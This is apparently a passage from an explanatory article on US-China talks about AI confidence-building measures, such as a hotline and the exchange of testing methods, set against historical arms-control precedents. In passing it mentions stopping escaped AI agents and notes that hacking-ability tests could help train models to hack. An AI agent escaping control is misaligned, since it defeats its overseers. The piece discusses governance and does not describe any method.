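Hawks object that even talks can help a rival. Officials who exchange testing methods could reveal which dangerous skills their own models have, and a good test of hacking ability is also useful for training a model to hack better. The two sides can reduce this risk by starting with topics that reveal less, such as how to stop an escaped agent. Dodge and Hochberg's wider charge that such frameworks are a diversion is harder to answer, because governments do sometimes hold meetings to avoid making decisions. Lonergan herself warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself.

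People who want strict limits worry that a hotline lets both governments claim progress while they continue to race. The 18 months of near silence after the 2024 nuclear statement support that worry. But the hotline did not displace a stricter agreement, because none was on offer. The 1963 hotline came weeks before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests and nine years before the first limits on strategic missiles, so a modest agreement need not prevent a stronger one.

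Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop exchanging information about its armed forces with the United States and European countries under the Vienna Document, a 2011 agreement. Lonergan points out that even a break from an established routine can be useful, because it may be an early warning of worse behaviour. The United States and China have no such routine for AI agents yet, so neither could tell whether the other's silence meant anything.
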